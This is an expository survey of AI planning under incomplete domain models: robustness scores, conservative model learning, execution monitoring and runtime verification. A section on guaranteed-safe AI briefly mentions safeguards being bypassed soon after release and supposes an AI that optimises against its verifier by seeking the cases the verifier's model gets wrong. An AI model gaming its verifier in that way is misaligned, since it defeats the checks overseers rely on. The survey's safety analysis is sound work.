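In *UniDomain*, Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how often symbolic plans fail for reasons other than motion. They used language models and models that interpret images to write small PDDL domains from 12,393 videos of robot demonstrations. For the tests, they merged 40 of these domains into one with 61 actions and 78 predicates. A model then wrote a problem file from a photograph and an instruction, and an ordinary planner solved it.

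The system succeeded on 85 of 100 household and block-stacking tasks. Ye and colleagues traced the failures to three causes:

| Cause | Share of failures | Part of the planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| The system misidentified or misplaced an object in the photograph. | 53.4% | initial state |
| The domain lacked an action or predicate that the task needed. | 33.3% | domain model |
| The system misread the instruction, for example by reversing the order of a stack. | 13.3% | goal |

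With 15 failures, these shares correspond to about eight, five and two tasks, so the exact percentages mean little. But the domain model was not the cause of roughly two-thirds of the failures, so a better set of actions would not have prevented them.

The breakdown also leaves out every failure of the robot's arm. Ye and colleagues wanted to test only the symbolic part, so a person operated the robot by remote control. A person can choose another grasp or reach around an obstacle without any instruction in the plan. The domain relies on such adjustments. For instance, its action for opening a drawer requires a free hand and a closed drawer, but doesn't require the space in front of the drawer to be clear.

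In *PSALM-V*, Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025) describe a system that learned the preconditions and effects of Blocksworld actions by trying them with a real robot arm. It recovered the reference domain exactly on all three tasks, after about nine steps on average. Its goal completion rate was 100% on one task and 50% on each of the other two, or 66.7% overall, and the arm sometimes failed to manipulate the blocks as intended. Three tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a system can match the reference domain perfectly and still leave tasks unfinished. The reference domain was the Blocksworld description that Srivastava and colleagues had criticised.

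Arm failures also make learning harder, because a slipped block can look like a missing precondition. PSALM-V gives each proposed precondition a belief between 0 and 1. The belief normally starts at 1 and falls by a fifth of its current value in each round that doesn't support the precondition, reaching about 0.11 after ten such rounds.

### Learning where a physical model holds

Some errors in a physical model are hard to correct but easy to avoid. CMAX, which Anirudh Vemula and other researchers introduced in 2020, handles such errors by changing the planner's costs instead of the model. The robot plans with its inaccurate model and compares each action's result with the prediction. When they differ, CMAX raises the cost of that action in that state and, in large state spaces, in similar states too. The planner then prefers routes through parts of the model that haven't yet proved wrong.

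For example, the model may predict that the gripper can lift ball 1 from above, while the real ball slips out. CMAX would penalize that grasp, and the next plan might take the ball from the side. Vemula and colleagues proved that the robot reaches its goal if, among other assumptions, there is always some route that avoids every action known to be wrongly modelled. If the ball is too slippery for any grasp, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. They demonstrated the method on a real robot that had to move an object whose mass was wrong in the model, and on an arm with a joint that didn't work.

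In 2021, Alex LaGrassa and Oliver Kroemer trained a program to predict how far a model's result would differ from the real one, and they allowed the planner to use the model only where the predicted error was small. They call this condition a model precondition. Model preconditions also let a planner combine several models, using a fast formula where it is accurate and a slow physics simulator elsewhere. They tested the method on real tasks in which a robot had to put a rod into a box or a closed drawer.

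CMAX relies on the model until an action goes wrong, so its first plan can be spurious, and the robot must be able to withstand the failure. A model precondition can prevent that first failure, but where training data is sparse, it may also exclude actions that would have worked.

Both methods compare predicted states with observed ones, so they can link an error only to what the robot observes. If the camera can't detect that a ball is wet, CMAX may associate the failed grasp with the ball's position. The planner would then avoid that position even after somebody replaces the ball with a dry one.

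## What can be guaranteed when the model is known to be incomplete?

People who write domain models often know which lines are doubtful. Suppose the person modeling the gripper domain doesn't know whether the robot's fingers can close around a second small ball while holding the first. If `pick` doesn't require `(free)`, the planner returns the five-step plan, which may fail. If `pick` does require it, the planner returns the seven-step plan, which may waste two steps. PDDL has no way to record the doubt, so researchers have extended it.

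### Counting risks

Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, let the model's author add statements about what the model covers, for example that an action has no unlisted preconditions or never makes a certain fact false. A plan that is valid in the model can have two kinds of risk where no such statement applies: an action may have an unlisted precondition that is false at that point, or it may destroy a fact that a later step or the goal needs. Garland and Lesh's program lists these risks in one backward pass through the plan, and they proved that a plan without risks works.

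They then tested whether plans with fewer risks succeed more often. Even small omissions from existing benchmark domains made almost every plan fail, so they generated artificial domains in which most plans still worked. When the plans differed only in the order of their actions, 76.7% of all plans succeeded, compared with 87.6% of the tenth with the fewest risks. When the plans differed in the choice of actions, the figures were 74.7% and 85.4%.

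Within each experiment, all the plans had the same length. The two gripper plans have different lengths, and comparing their risk counts is misleading. If `pick` lacks `(free)` and the author vouches for nothing, the five-step plan has 14 risks and the seven-step plan has 20, because it has more steps. If the author vouches for everything except the preconditions of `pick`, each plan has two risks, one per pick, even though the doubt about `free` affects only the five-step plan.

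### Weighing candidate models

In *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do have the model's author list possible preconditions and effects, each with a probability of being real. In their example, a gripper may have a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls, so `pick` has the possible precondition that the ball is light.

With $K$ such annotations, there are $2^K$ candidate models, because each annotation is either real or not. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the candidates in which it works:

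$R(\pi) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ works in } D_i} \Pr(D_i)$.

Suppose `pick` requires `free` with probability 0.3. The five-step plan works only if `free` isn't required, so its robustness is 0.7. The seven-step plan works either way, so its robustness is 1.0. Now suppose the author also wonders whether the robot could roll a ball through the doorway, and gives `drop` the possible precondition `(robot-at ?x)` with probability 0.9. If that precondition isn't required, the four-step plan that never leaves room A works.

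| Does `pick` require `free`? | Does `drop` require `robot-at`? | Probability | Four steps | Five steps | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.27 | fails | fails | works |
| yes | no | 0.03 | works | fails | works |
| no | yes | 0.63 | fails | works | works |
| no | no | 0.07 | works | works | works |
| Robustness | | | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Which plan is best depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose a failure is as bad as $L$ extra steps. The expected totals are then $4 + 0.9L$, $5 + 0.3L$ and $7$ steps. The four-step plan is best if $L$ is below about 1.7, the five-step plan if $L$ is between 1.7 and 6.7, and the seven-step plan above that. If a dropped ball takes three steps to retrieve, the five-step plan is a reasonable gamble. The threshold also depends on the size of the job. For ten balls, carrying everything at once saves 18 steps, so the gamble is worthwhile as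 long as $L$ is below 60.

The probability describes the model author's uncertainty about whether `pick` requires `free`, not variation in how the gripper performs. If `pick` requires `free`, every attempt to pick up a second ball fails, and if it doesn't, every attempt works. The ten-ball plan that carries everything at once therefore also has a robustness of 0.7. If each of its nine extra picks instead had an independent 30% chance of slipping, the plan would succeed only about 4% of the time.

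The score also depends on what happens after a failed step. Nguyen and colleagues assume that an impossible action does nothing and the robot carries on, so a plan can include backup steps. For example, the robot can try to carry both balls, put down whatever it has, then drive back and try to pick up ball 2 again. This nine-step plan works in every candidate. But if the robot stops at the first impossible action, the plan always fails, because either the second pick or the repeated pick is impossible.

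### Computing robustness

With two annotations we can check every candidate, but 20 annotations give more than a million. Nguyen and colleagues prove that computing robustness is #P-complete, even when all candidates are equally likely. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

Computing a plan's robustness can involve counting. Suppose a factory has several machines, each of which may or may not work, and each order can be filled by either of two particular machines. The plan is to try every order on both of its machines. The plan's robustness is the share of combinations of working machines that fill every order, and nobody knows a fast way to count those combinations in general.

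To find robust plans, Nguyen and colleagues translate the problem into conformant probabilistic planning, in which the starting state is uncertain and the robot can't observe anything as it goes. The doubt about `pick` becomes a hidden fact that never changes:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?b - ball ?x - room)
  :effect (and
    (when (and (at ?b ?x) (robot-at ?x) (needs-free) (free))
      (and (holding ?b) (not (at ?b ?x)) (not (free))))
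    (when (and (at ?b ?x) (robot-at ?x) (not (needs-free)))
      (and (holding ?b) (not (at ?b ?x)) (not (free))))))
```

Initially, `needs-free` is true with probability 0.3. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.8. An action with $k$ annotations needs $2^k$ clauses.

The translation is exact but slow. In one experiment, robots from up to five manufacturers loaded heavy containers onto trucks, and each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of being unable to do so. A plan that tries robots from $k$ manufacturers has a robustness of $1 - 0.7^k$, or 0.83 for all five. Five manufacturers give only 32 candidate models, but the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-step plan with a robustness of at least 0.3, and about nine minutes to find a 66-step plan for at least 0.4. The longer plan used all five manufacturers,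 although two would have been enough, since $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$.

Those figures also assume that the manufacturers' faults are independent. If all five bought the same weak motor, the chance of success would be 0.3 no matter how many robots the plan tried.

Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, avoid the translation. Their planner, DeFault, labels each fact along a plan with the candidates in which the plan would fail to achieve it. To save time, it can compare plans by their diagnoses instead of counting failing candidates. A diagnosis is a minimal combination of annotations that would make the plan fail. The five-step plan has one diagnosis, which is that `pick` requires `free`, and the seven-step plan has none.

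Experiments on four domains with up to ten thousand annotations compared DeFault with an optimistic version that used the annotations only to make optimistic assumptions. The version that counted single-annotation diagnoses found the more robust plan 629 times, compared with 155 for the optimistic version. But the optimistic version solved 1,751 problems, compared with 1,075 for the version that counted diagnoses. A conformant probabilistic planner given translated problems solved 232.

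Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, report that their planner PISA beat a leading planner for incomplete models on both robustness and speed in most of the domains they tested. PISA estimates robustness during the search instead of translating the problem. An extension uses plans that have already worked, which reduces how much the model's author has to annotate.

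### Guarantees without weights

An author who doesn't trust the weights can insist on a plan that works in every candidate model. If the robot stops at the first failure and all preconditions and goals are positive, this is easier than computing robustness. The author makes a single pessimistic model in which every possible precondition is required, every possible deletion happens and no possible addition does. This model is one of the candidates, and no other candidate requires more, deletes more or adds less. A plan therefore works in all of them exactly when it works in the pessimistic one, so an ordinary planner can find such a plan and VAL can check it.

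However, a plan that works in every candidate model may not exist. For example, if the author adds a 1% chance that `move` requires `free`, no plan for the two balls works in every candidate any more, though the seven-step plan still works with probability 0.99.

A conservative model is learned from records of successful actions instead of the model author's doubts. The best-known method is safe action model learning (SAM). It initially assumes that an action requires every condition that held the first time the action succeeded, then drops any condition that was absent in a later success.

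Suppose the robot has only ever carried one ball to room B. Its gripper was full during its only drive, so the learned `move` requires a gripper that is not free. Under this model the robot can't drive back for ball 2, and the two-ball problem has no plan. Learning from one recorded run of the seven-step plan, which includes a drive with an empty gripper, removes the condition.

*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) proves that every plan made with such a model works in the real one. It also proves that, for any chosen $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, enough example runs ensure with probability at least $1 - \delta$ that the learned model fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of problems like those in the examples. The number of runs needed grows only linearly with the size of the model. A learner with too few examples therefore misses valid plans, as SAM did in the TPP domain, but doesn't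 produce invalid ones.

Later work extends the method to richer models. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers effects that depend on the situation, such as when moving a bag also moves its contents. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) covers quantities such as battery charge. Its basic method needs at least one more independent observation of an action than there are relevant quantities. For two quantities, it needs at least three observations that don't lie on a straight line. An improved version can use an action after a single observation.

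*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) computes all the models that fit the examples and derives a pessimistic and an optimistic model from them. These are learned counterparts of the cautious and generous models that an author can write by hand, so plans from the pessimistic model and unsolvability certificates from the optimistic model can be trusted.

Conservative learning can also catch conditions nobody suspected. If the records include whether each ball was wet, and the robot has only ever picked up dry ones, the learned `pick` requires a dry ball. If the records omit wetness, the guarantee fails because the real action depends on something the model can't represent.

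A statistical guarantee doesn't require an accurate model. One can freeze the model and the planner, draw new jobs that played no part in building either, and count the failures. With 500 such jobs and three failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%. *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* measures how often a plan ends within a set tolerance of its goal despite noise and uncertainty. It suggests this measure for domains such as traffic control, where reaching an acceptable region is often sufficient.

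These tests include wet balls as often as they occur. But the result is an average, so a 1% failure rate could mean that every job with two heavy balls fails. The result also applies only to the planner tested, because a better planner may find shorter plans that depend on model errors the old one never used. If the model's author corrects it after a failure, the old jobs are no longer a fair test of the new model.

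| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness score | the probability that the plan works | The real model is among the candidates, and their probabilities are right. |
| Plan for every candidate | the plan works | The real model is among the candidates. |
| Conservative learned model | every plan from the model works | Actions behave consistently, and the records include every fact that matters. |
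| Held-out runs | a limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence | Future jobs resemble the tested ones, and the model and planner stay the same. |

### World models in safety proofs

The same problem arises in a proposal for making advanced AI systems safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that a safety-critical AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee made from three components:

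- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In classical planning, these correspond roughly to the domain model, the goal and VAL.

When the world model is a named component, its adequacy becomes a requirement. By their definition, it should include every possible effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. Overestimating is safer because a proof that no harm occurs resembles an unsolvability certificate, which stays valid if the model is too permissive but can become invalid if the model is too restrictive. The model therefore needs to include every relevant effect of anything the system might do.

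One argument for this approach is that testing has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a driver having to intervene, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence in that bound is about 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million such miles. The estimate may also stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

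The main objection is that nobody knows how to obtain such a world model. Software can use a short description of a robot arm to prove that the arm stays inside a cage. A proof that an AI system never causes a person harm would need a model of people, institutions and other AI systems, and of how they respond to what the system does. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise, though they cite existing proposals and note that a definition for one context can be enough. This suggests that the approach will work first for narrow systems, whose surroundings engineers can control.

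Another objection is that their argument about testing also applies to world models. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that test results won't carry over to those situations. A world model fitted to past data won't carry over either, as Stern and colleagues' Goldminer result illustrates on a small scale.

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to illustrate how theory can extend beyond the data in a way that a list of tests can't. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports careful modelling, but bridge engineers choose designs that their theory covers. An AI system that optimises its plans against a verifier could search for situations that the verifier's model gets wrong, which a bridge doesn't do.

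They also allow for uncertainty about the model by using a set or probability distribution of world models instead of one. This is the same idea as weighting the $2^K$ gripper models, and it has the same gap. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most $\varepsilon$ if the truth is among the models, and there is a probability $\eta$ that it isn't. Then all we can conclude is

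$P(\text{harm}) \leq (1-\eta)\,\varepsilon + \eta$.

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and $\eta$ at 1%, the limit is about 1%. Further work on the proof would hardly lower it, so effort should go into reducing $\eta$. The certificate gives no value for $\eta$, which somebody has to estimate from tests and experience.

As of early 2026, obtaining the model was still an open research problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, calls for agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings while building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. As evidence that this is feasible, it cites methods that learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, and others that use a learned model to improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee. These methods are useful components, but nobody seems to have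 published a guarantee of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe for an AI system acting in an open environment.

### Conditions nobody annotated

Nguyen and colleagues assume that a fact matters to an action only if the model's author has listed it as a definite or possible precondition or effect. The seven-step plan's robustness of 1.0 therefore accounts for only one or two specific doubts about the model.

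An author can cover more possible errors by treating every omission as a possible mistake. The correct gripper domain has 19 places where an action could mention one of its own facts as a positive precondition, addition or deletion but doesn't, which gives $2^{19}$ = 524,288 candidate models. The seven extra additions can't harm the plan, and additions already in the file cancel four of the seven extra deletions. Any one of the other three deletions or the five extra preconditions would make the plan fail. If each omission has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the plan's robustness is about $0.99^8$, or 92%.

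None of the 19 concerns wetness, because the domain has no word for it. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) addresses models that lack whole features. It uses records of how people carried out similar tasks to search for candidate models that include what the designer left out, then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across those candidates. For example, if people always dried a ball before lifting it, that would be evidence of a condition the model lacks. Its tests removed features from complete models, so each case had a correct answer. People's behaviour can also reveal only the conditions they respond to.

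The author could also add a catch-all annotation to `pick`, with a 1% chance that something else prevents the action. The seven-step plan's robustness would fall from 1.0 to 0.99 and the five-step plan's from 0.7 to 0.693. These figures are more realistic, but they don't change the choice between the plans, and the model still doesn't identify which ball the robot should leave alone.

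## Can a wrong model be noticed while the plan runs?

Execution monitoring can reveal errors in the model by comparing its predictions with what the robot observes while carrying out the plan. For example, if the model wrongly lets the robot pick up a second ball, the robot's sensors will detect only one ball in the gripper after the second pick. The technique goes back to Shakey, the robot that STRIPS planned for.

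### What the rest of the plan needs

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described the first version of PLANEX, a program that carried out STRIPS plans. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, improved it. They thought replanning after every action would take too long, and STRIPS needed between 2 and 12½ minutes to find plans of four to seven steps. PLANEX instead used a table, prepared in advance, of the facts that each remaining part of the plan needs.

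Planning researchers now call this calculation regression. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, define the regression of a condition over an action as what must hold before the action for the condition to hold afterwards. Let $N_i$ be the facts that the plan still needs after step $i$. For a valid plan of $n$ steps with positive preconditions and goals,

$N_n = g$ and $N_{i-1} = (N_i \setminus eff_i^+) \cup pre_i^+$.

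In words, take the facts needed after a step, remove the ones the step adds, and include its preconditions. The correct seven-step gripper plan gives this table:

| Next step | Facts that the remaining steps need |
|---|---|
| 1. pick(ball1, A) | at(ball1, A), at(ball2, A), robot-at(A), free |
| 2. move(A, B) | holding(ball1), at(ball2, A), robot-at(A) |
| 3. drop(ball1, B) | holding(ball1), at(ball2, A), robot-at(B) |
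| 4. move(B, A) | at(ball1, B), at(ball2, A), robot-at(B), free |
| 5. pick(ball2, A) | at(ball1, B), at(ball2, A), robot-at(A), free |
| 6. move(A, B) | at(ball1, B), holding(ball2), robot-at(A) |
| 7. drop(ball2, B) | at(ball1, B), holding(ball2), robot-at(B) |
| none | at(ball1, B), at(ball2, B) |

Before each action, PLANEX starts at the bottom of such a table and works upwards until it finds a row whose facts are all true. It then carries out that row's action. This lets it deal with several surprises in the gripper domain:

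- Ball 1 slips during the first pick and stays on the floor of room A. Row 1 is still true, so PLANEX repeats the pick.
- Ball 1 falls out of the gripper just as the robot enters room B. Row 4 is true, so PLANEX skips the drop and sends the robot back for ball 2.
- Somebody carries ball 2 to room B while the robot is putting ball 1 down there. The last row is true, so PLANEX stops.
- Ball 1 falls out in room A and the robot drives on to room B without it. No row is true, so PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan. Fikes and colleagues observe that a few steps usually suffice to get back to the old plan, and here a single move does.

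If room A also contained a ball that wasn't part of the goal, that ball wouldn't appear in any row, and PLANEX wouldn't react if it were moved. PLANEX checks the rows against the robot's database of facts, so it can react to a slipped ball only if something has recorded the slip in that database.

### The faulty plan under the same monitor

Now suppose `pick` lacks the precondition `(free)`, and the planner has returned the five-step plan that picks up both balls before moving. Regression uses the same faulty file, so `free` appears in none of the rows:

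| Next step | Facts that the remaining steps need | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. pick(ball1, A) | at(ball1, A), at(ball2, A), robot-at(A) | all true |
| 2. pick(ball2, A) | holding(ball1), at(ball2, A), robot-at(A) | all true |
| 3. move(A, B) | holding(ball1), holding(ball2), robot-at(A) | holding(ball2) is false |

The gripper is full before step 2, but the monitor doesn't check whether it is free. The error becomes visible only after the second pick fails.

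A missing effect can be easier to catch. If `pick` requires `free` but never deletes it, the planner returns the same five steps. Row 2 now includes `free`, because the second pick requires it and it is still true in the model. The sensors report a full gripper after step 1, so the monitor stops the robot before it attempts the impossible pick.

With perfect sensors, the monitor always detects a failure that keeps the plan from reaching its goal, because the last row is the goal. But it may detect the failure only after the robot has done something harmful.

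### Replanning with the same mistake

PLANEX doesn't get past the failed second pick. If ball 1 is still in the gripper, row 2 is the lowest true row, so under the published rule PLANEX would keep repeating pick(ball2, A).

Replanning doesn't help either. With ball 1 in the gripper, the shortest plan in the faulty model has four steps: pick up ball 2, drive to room B and drop both balls. The shortest plan that works has six steps, so a planner that minimises length returns the failed pick as the first step of its new plan, however often the monitor calls it.

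Many systems respond to failure by replanning. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, a 2025 survey, describes software that halts an action and replans if the action is stuck, failing or taking too long. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) does something similar for computer tasks such as reading a data file, using a test function to check whether each action had its expected effect and replanning if one fails. Replanning works well when the failure was an accident, but when the cause is a precondition missing from the action model, the planner needs a different model.

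The failure itself contains enough information to correct the gripper model. A program can compare the pick that worked with the pick that didn't:

| Fact about the ball and room in the action | Before pick(ball1, A), which worked | Before pick(ball2, A), which failed |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is in the room | true | true |
| The robot is in the room | true | true |
| The gripper is free | true | false |
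| The robot is holding the ball | false | false |

Only `free` differs, so it is the only missing precondition that would explain both results, though a repair program that may also change effects would have more candidates. Once `pick` requires `free`, the planner returns the six-step plan, and the robot finishes the job after eight attempted actions instead of seven.

Correcting the precondition also helps with other balls. CMAX, which raises the cost of an action that went wrong, would stop the planner from choosing pick(ball2, A) again. But with 100 balls in room A, the planner might try the others one by one unless CMAX also penalised similar situations.

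In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot agent lists the outcomes it expects from each skill and checks them after the skill runs. Suppose it has glued one block to another and expects a lift to raise both. If the blocks separate, the sequence stops. The agent can then revise the plan, gather more information, change its estimates of physical quantities, or edit the program that simulates the world.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar check for a benchmark of small interactive games. A coding agent writes a program that predicts what the game will display after each action. When the agent carries out a plan, another program compares each prediction with the real display and stops at the first difference. The agent has instructions to treat the difference as an error in the model and fix it before continuing. A separate check tests whether the model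 still reproduces recordings of earlier attempts, to catch fixes that break something else. However, the agent can bypass all this because it also has direct access to the game.

The model has no fact for wetness, so if a pick fails because the ball is wet, a program cannot add the missing precondition. It can only treat the failure as an accident or forbid picking up that ball.

### Checking each transition against a proof

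PLANEX tests whether a plan can still reach its goal. A safety proof covers every moment on the way to the goal, so its monitor must check something different. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a proof about a mathematical model makes the real system safe only to the extent that the model is adequate.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, check whether a model fits the real system while the system runs. The method applies to software that controls a physical process, such as a car or a train. An engineer first proves that a model of the controller and the physics never reaches an unsafe state. A theorem prover then derives from that model a formula for testing whether two successive sensor readings fit the model.

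Their running example is a water tank with a maximum level $m$. The controller sets the flow $f$, between $-1$ (draining) and $1$ (filling), and runs again after at most $\varepsilon$ seconds. Let $x$ be the level at the last reading, and let $x^+$, $f^+$ and $t^+$ be the new level, the chosen flow and the time that has passed. The monitor accepts the transition if

$-1 \leq f^+ \leq \dfrac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$, $\quad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+$, $\quad x \geq 0$, $\quad x^+ \geq 0$ and $0 \leq t^+ \leq \varepsilon$.

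Suppose $m = 1$, $\varepsilon = 2$ and the level is 0.4. The largest permitted flow is then 0.3. If the controller chooses 0.2, the level should be 0.8 two seconds later. If the sensor reads 0.9, the tank hasn't overflowed, but the monitor rejects the transition because the level has risen faster than the model allows. A monitor that tested only whether $x \leq m$ would not raise the alarm until the tank was overflowing.

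The guarantee holds if somebody has proved the model safe, the system starts in a state that the proof covers, and every observed transition passes the test. The model then allows the whole run, so the proof covers it. In effect, the monitor tests the matching condition for a working plan, but only on the transitions that happen.

Once a transition fails the test, the proof no longer covers what happens next. To stay safe, the system must then start a verified fallback action early enough. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each command that no disturbance up to a stated size could make the system unsafe before the next check. If one could, the fallback takes over. This works only if the actual disturbances stay within that size and the checks come at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. If the deviation can be arbitrarily large, no monitor can guarantee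 safety between two readings.

Mitsch and Platzer tested the monitors in a simulation of the water tank, with readings every two seconds. At 4 seconds the controller issued an unsafe command. The controller monitor, which checks commands before the valves receive them, rejected it, and the fallback drained the tank. From 12 seconds, an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 per second raised the level. The command was fine, so the controller monitor did not reject it, but the model monitor detected the deviation at the next reading, at 14 seconds. By then the tank held an extra 0.1, or a tenth of its capacity. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

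A monitor that checked the exact equation for the water level would raise constant false alarms on a real tank, because no sensor or valve is perfect. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add the expected sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance to the model and prove that version safe. The monitor then tolerates errors of the expected size. If it still raises frequent alarms, they recommend revising the model.

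Later work brought the method closer to real machines. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a verified checker for the safety proofs and lists a 2019 paper by Rose Bohrer and colleagues on a "safety net" for ground robots that follow waypoints.

### Harm, hidden effects and actions without an undo

If the balls are flasks of acid, the monitor may correctly detect a failed second pick but too late to help, because the robot may have dropped the first flask while trying to grasp the second. If it did, no row of the table will be true again, and no new plan can repair the flask.

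One response is to check for problems while an action is still under way. *ConditionNET* (2025) trains a neural network to judge from a camera image whether an action's precondition holds, its effect holds, or neither does. If somebody takes away a bottle while the robot is reaching for it, the network can detect that the precondition no longer holds, whereas models that check only the result detect the failure at the end. Because the network learns preconditions from images, it might also learn a condition missing from a PDDL file, if the training images show it.

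An agent can also question an action before taking it. An agent that works with a user's files or accounts can do damage that is hard to reverse, so the agent in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes conjectures about a planned action and tries to refute them. A language model would probably propose a conjecture about whether the gripper is empty, but it is less likely to propose one about a condition specific to one warehouse.

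Sensors can also miss deviations. Of the 22 facts that the gripper plan needs after its seven steps, four concern a ball that isn't in the same room as the robot. If a child takes ball 2 while the robot is in room B, the robot can't detect the loss until it drives back. Sensors may never detect other effects, such as a hairline crack in a flask. Mitsch and Platzer extended their method to systems with partial and uncertain measurements in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), but a monitor can still detect a deviation only if it affects some measurement.

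### How often monitors help, and how often they mislead

Little and Muise measured how often a plan can still succeed after an unexpected change. They simulated plans from eight domains and changed one randomly chosen variable at a random step in each run. Their monitor then searched for a point from which the rest of the plan would still work, much as PLANEX does. They ran 10,000 trials per problem in each of four configurations. The table shows some of the rates of recovery without replanning, for the smallest and largest problem in each domain.

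| Domain | Smallest problem | Largest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring power after a fault | 71.6% | 18.9% |
| Lifts | 67.3% | 48.3% |
| Shifting maze | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| Blocksworld | 24.5% | 2.2% |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Little and Muise conclude that the monitor avoided replanning about half the time. In the configuration they tabulate, the average over all eight domains is lower, at 37% for the smallest problems and 19% for the largest.

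These rates don't measure how often a monitor detects a wrong model, because the experiment changed the state of the world and left the action model correct. Measuring that would require planting errors in the action model and counting both the errors the monitor catches and its false alarms.

False alarms matter because most steps succeed. For illustration, suppose one step in a hundred fails, the monitor detects 95% of the failures, and it wrongly reports a failure after 2% of the successful steps. Only about a third of its alarms are then real:

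$\dfrac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.32$.

A 50-step plan has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if every step works. EMPIRIC faces a similar tradeoff. It counts an expected outcome as unmet if the outcome is false in more than half of its sampled guesses about the world, and a stricter rule would catch more failures but also interrupt more successful plans. The game-playing agent's task is easier because it can compare two displays exactly.

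A false alarm wastes little time if the robot only checks again. It does more damage if a program responds by changing the model, because each unnecessary precondition it adds rules out plans that would have worked. If the program waits for a second, independent reading to confirm the failure, about 96% of the confirmed alarms in this example are real, but it misses about one failure in ten.
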